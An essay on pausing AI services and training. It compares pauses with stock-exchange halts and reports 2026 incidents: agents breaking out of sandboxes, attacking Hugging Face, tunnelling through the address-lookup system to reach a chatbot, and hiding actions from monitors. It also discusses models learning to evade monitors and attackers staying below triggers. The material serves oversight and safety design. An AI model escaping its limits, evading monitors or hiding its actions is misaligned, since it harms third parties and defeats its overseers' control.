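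On 8 July the agents made their first outside connection, to a public bug-tracking site, more than three days before they obtained data from Hugging Face. OpenAI did not act on this signal. The package server had to fetch software from outside, so some outside traffic was normal, and a trigger based on the amount of traffic might have missed the connection. A list of approved addresses would have exposed it at once.

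Security-filter hits would have been much less useful as a trigger. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but the test consisted of hacking tasks, so the filters would also have flagged agents that followed the rules.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. With the 30-minute rule, staff would have had enough time to stop it. But OpenAI made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what behaviour to look for, and METR did not check the estimate.

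The three pauses would have had very different effects on the attack. Account pauses would have done little unless they reached nearly every agent. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, so pausing the first one after that would have left the second free to continue. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped together. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents were still downloading Hugging Face's source code more than 23 hours later.

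A model pause would have been more effective but poorly targeted. METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model, which few people at OpenAI used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. Pausing both models would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test. Stopping every ExploitGym run, whichever model it used, would have made more sense. OpenAI did this on 19 July, and it is building a tool to stop runs by type of work, agent or test. One kind of test is therefore a useful fourth scope for pausing a provider's internal work.

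OpenAI had in effect already tried a capability pause on 5 July, when it took the package server offline for all agents. It then removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, hours after the tests had resumed, because the rebuilt server still had another way out.

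## How long an AI pause should last and how it should end

OpenAI's package server was offline for two days in July 2026, but this did not fix it because the remaining route to the internet was still open. Stock exchanges rarely have this problem because the auction that ends a trading pause also tests whether the market is ready to resume trading.

An AI service has no equivalent of a stock's reopening auction. Customers will normally want to return as soon as they can, so the provider can't use their return to judge whether the danger has passed and has to find out some other way.

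### When a timed pause is enough

A timed pause works when the problem will end without anybody fixing it. The simplest case is a false trigger. The invented platform in the previous section had about 1.3 false triggers a day if it paused at seven blocked actions in five minutes. With an automatic restart after 15 minutes, it would be paused for about 20 minutes a day because of false triggers. If a person had to investigate for two hours before each restart, it would be paused for more than two and a half hours a day.

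The automatic restart also gives an attacker a second chance, so the platform could restart by itself after the first trigger but wait for a person if another comes within an hour. Chance alone would cause a second trigger within the hour about 5 percent of the time, so staff would have to handle a false second trigger about every two weeks. An attack that raised blocked actions from two to eight per window would almost certainly set off the second trigger.

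| Fault | Is a timed pause enough? | What the provider needs to do before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance rise in the count | Yes | Nothing |
| Agents retrying a tool that is briefly down | Usually | Check that the tool works |
| Attacker using a customer's account | No | Close the account or replace its credentials |
| Gap in the barrier around agents | No | Close the gap and look for others |
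| Model that tends to break its limits | No | Retrain the model or withdraw it |
| Training tasks that reward cheating | No | Repair or remove the tasks |

One incident can combine several of these faults. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run could not find an answer with its search tool. It found that the system that looks up internet addresses could reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the incident. OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers. It also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly.

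### The pauses of 2026

People, not automatic rules, decided on the largest AI pauses of 2026. OpenAI explained its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its restart in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of the work the two companies stopped was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

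| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, could be a dangerous hacker | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, September | The agent that reached the chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attempts to break out |
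| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluations | Models broke into real systems during tests | Other organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Testers follow a set of safety practices |
| Anthropic, riskier training | The same incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks | A new monitor, plus manual review of some tasks |
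| Anthropic, from November | No incident | First training stage of the next model | At least six weeks, until January | The company is satisfied with its progress on safety |

The shortest of these pauses lasted about a thousand times as long as a Level 1 market halt, which is reasonable because the companies were rebuilding their systems. OpenAI says the work delayed its research and cost a great deal. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

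OpenAI and Anthropic restarted in stages. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped the most capable models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then decided task by task what else could resume, giving safety research priority for the new environments. Anthropic resumed its internal hacking tests sooner than the outside ones. On 31 August, some of its riskier training tasks were still on hold until a person reviewed them or a better monitor was available.

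The last row of the table comes from press reports of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused general release of new advanced models.

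### What could replace the auction

A provider could replace the auction with four conditions: a stated cause, repeated tests, a staged return of traffic and an outside check.

Stating the cause of a pause lets other people judge whether the repair fits the fault. That was hard to judge in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites, but OpenAI's report gave the chatbot incident as the reason. The two incidents would need different repairs, because closing a gap in network controls does little about agents that are allowed onto the internet and misbehave there.

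Testers should then try to reproduce the fault. OpenAI built decoy targets into the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

A clean result is less reassuring when the fault is rare. If each agent has a probability p of breaking out, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

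1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one agent in 1,000 would break out. A provider that ran 100 tests would see nothing wrong about 90 percent of the time. If it then restarted 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, the chance of at least one breakout would be 70 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of any breakout among the 1,200 was below 5 percent, it would need about 70,000 tests without a breakout. One breakout can matter a great deal because other agents may follow it, as they did in July.

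The tests may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the summer's, and it has since added a hacking task with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the existing tests did not cover, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

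A staged return can catch some of what the tests miss, but a small first stage produces little evidence. At full traffic, the invented platform blocks two actions in each five-minute window. It could stay at each stage until normal behaviour would have produced ten blocked actions.

| Share of traffic | Time at this stage |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 42 hours |
| 10 percent | 4 hours |
| 50 percent | 50 minutes |

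The platform would return to full traffic after about two days, with nearly all of that time at 1 percent. If it stopped the return whenever a stage had 16 or more blocked actions, it would detect a doubled rate of blocked actions about 84 percent of the time at each stage and stop a healthy service about 5 percent of the time. Starting at 5 percent would shorten the first stage to about eight hours but expose five times as many customers. These figures assume that blocked actions are independent, so a platform whose agents retry in bursts would have to wait longer.

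The 2026 restarts did least to meet the condition of an outside check. OpenAI told its AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, and they succeeded. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

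The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

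Verification before the restart need not take long. METR's investigation of the July attack took six days on site, and checking a list of repairs should be quicker than reconstructing an attack. Six days would be too long to pause a single account, but it would have fitted into any of the pauses in the table.

### Rules and discretion

Exchanges cannot change a halt threshold without a public filing and the SEC's approval. This stops an exchange from loosening a threshold just when a halt would lose it business, but it also makes fixing a flawed rule slow. The faulty reopening auctions of August 2015 were not fully replaced until November 2017, and an AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

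AI companies can rewrite their own commitments much more easily. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

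One argument against a company pausing alone is that less careful rivals may take the lead. Anthropic said in August that it wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. Amodei argued in November that stopping development altogether was "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

But the exception is very wide. Amodei himself says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could nearly always claim that its lead is too small. Voluntary pauses have continued, although the AI policy newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Outsiders have no way to predict when a company will choose to pause.

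In August, for example, OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, while Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying a training run, though no incident had prompted it.

Commercial pressure may affect how long a pause lasts. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to investors who want new models quickly, although Amodei says the wait may become longer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have objected to it, but one day's price can move for many reasons.

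Discretion is still useful for starting a pause. A list of triggers written in advance probably would not have included a chatbot reached through an address-lookup system. Discretion is riskier when staff use it to dismiss an alarm or end a pause. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before use. Yet it later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

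OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts rightly makes a pause the default when there is doubt. But this can go wrong, as it did in the September incident, when the training run failed to stop automatically as it should have, and staff were then unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. AI companies could test their stop mechanisms the way exchanges and trading firms rehearse their halts every year.

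A sensible compromise would let a company tighten a threshold or begin a pause immediately, but require public notice and an outside review before it loosened a threshold or restarted a whole model. Amodei wants the law to go further and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A legal threshold would bind rivals too, which answers the objection about competition, at least within one country. But it could go out of date as quickly as the 1988 market triggers did, so it would need regular review.

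### Customers who depend on the service

A pause can itself cause harm. If a hospital uses an AI service to summarise patient records and the service stops during a busy night, doctors have to read the full records, and some may miss something. The harm to patients could be more serious than any financial loss to a shareholder who cannot sell for 15 minutes.

Anthropic frustrated cybersecurity and technology companies when it suspended its latest models in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Anthropic had opened its Mythos model to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, did not think the model was dangerous enough yet to need restricting.

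Exempting hospitals from pauses would be a mistake, because an attacker with a hospital's password could then keep using the full service during a pause. Keeping a limited service running for hospitals would be safer. Summarising a record does not require a model to browse the internet or run code, so a provider could switch off those functions and leave the rest. If the model itself is at fault, an older one could take over, provided the hospital has already tested it.

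Smaller pauses also help. OpenAI's live service can pause a single task when a monitor suspects unauthorised behaviour. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be asked to review the action and continue. In software that connects to the model directly, as a hospital's probably would, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks. A customer's software therefore needs a way to handle tasks that stop halfway. For example, it could save progress so that an agent moving records between two systems does not leave half of them behind.

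Short false pauses can fit within ordinary service standards. A provider that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which is enough for two false pauses of 15 minutes. A pause of several days would use up years of allowed downtime, which is another reason to require stronger evidence before pausing a whole model.

### Moving to another provider

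AI providers do not halt together as US stock exchanges do, and customers can often switch to another provider within minutes. Hugging Face switched in July when filters blocked its investigation.

Whether customers defeat a pause by switching providers depends on the source of the danger. If one provider's model tends to break out of its limits, the pause still works when customers switch to a model without this fault, and the lost business gives the provider a reason to fix its model. If the danger comes from a malicious customer, that customer brings it to the next provider. Providers would then need to warn one another about the account, much as a primary listing exchange notifies every trading venue of a pause.

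Switching can also overload the providers that are still running. Suppose one company handles 40 percent of all requests and two others handle 30 percent each. If the largest pauses and its customers split equally between the other two, each must handle two-thirds more requests than usual. A trigger based on total traffic could then pause a healthy service. Counting blocked actions per thousand agents would avoid most of these false triggers, but the extra load could still slow the service for everyone.

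Long pauses in training make the competitive problem worse, because rivals gain ground every week. Anthropic proposes coordination that outsiders can verify. It also insists that the coordination be lawful, which is a further obstacle because an agreement among competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law.

### Behaviour near the threshold

Customers who expect a pause might hurry to send their requests first, like the investors in the magnet effect. In a market, this makes the halt more likely because every sale pushes the price nearer the threshold. Early requests would also make a pause more likely at an AI service that paused when total traffic reached a threshold. If the service instead counted attempts to use forbidden systems, an ordinary customer who sent a day's work early would hardly change the count. The provider can also publish its rules without publishing how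 close the count is to the threshold.

The rush after a pause is probably a bigger problem. If requests keep arriving during a 15-minute pause, a service with 25 percent spare capacity needs an hour to clear the backlog, and one with 10 percent needs two and a half hours. Restoring service in stages makes the queue longer. Providers could let customers withdraw requests they no longer need. They could also spread out agents' retries by giving them different waiting times.

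Attackers try to stay just below the threshold. Suppose the provider pauses any account that has ten blocked actions in five minutes. An attacker could make nine attempts in every window, or 2,592 a day, without setting off a pause. If a normal account averages two blocked actions per window, or 576 a day, the provider could add a daily limit of 700. A normal account would almost never reach 700 by chance, but the attacker would reach it in about six and a half hours. Someone who knew both limits could still make 699 attempts a day, or spread the attack across many accounts. To catch an attack spread across accounts, the provider would have to look for accounts that share targets or methods.

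An AI model may learn to stay below a threshold without anyone intending it. If a training run lowers the model's reward whenever a monitor flags it, the model can get more reward by behaving well or by evading the monitor. Anthropic modified its new monitor for reinforcement learning to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

Agents could also keep their actions out of the count. One weakness METR and Redwood found at OpenAI would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A trigger that counts suspicious actions would have shown nothing unusual. The provider can reduce this risk by comparing the monitor's records with an independent count, such as the number of commands its servers ran, and pausing the agents if the two do not match.
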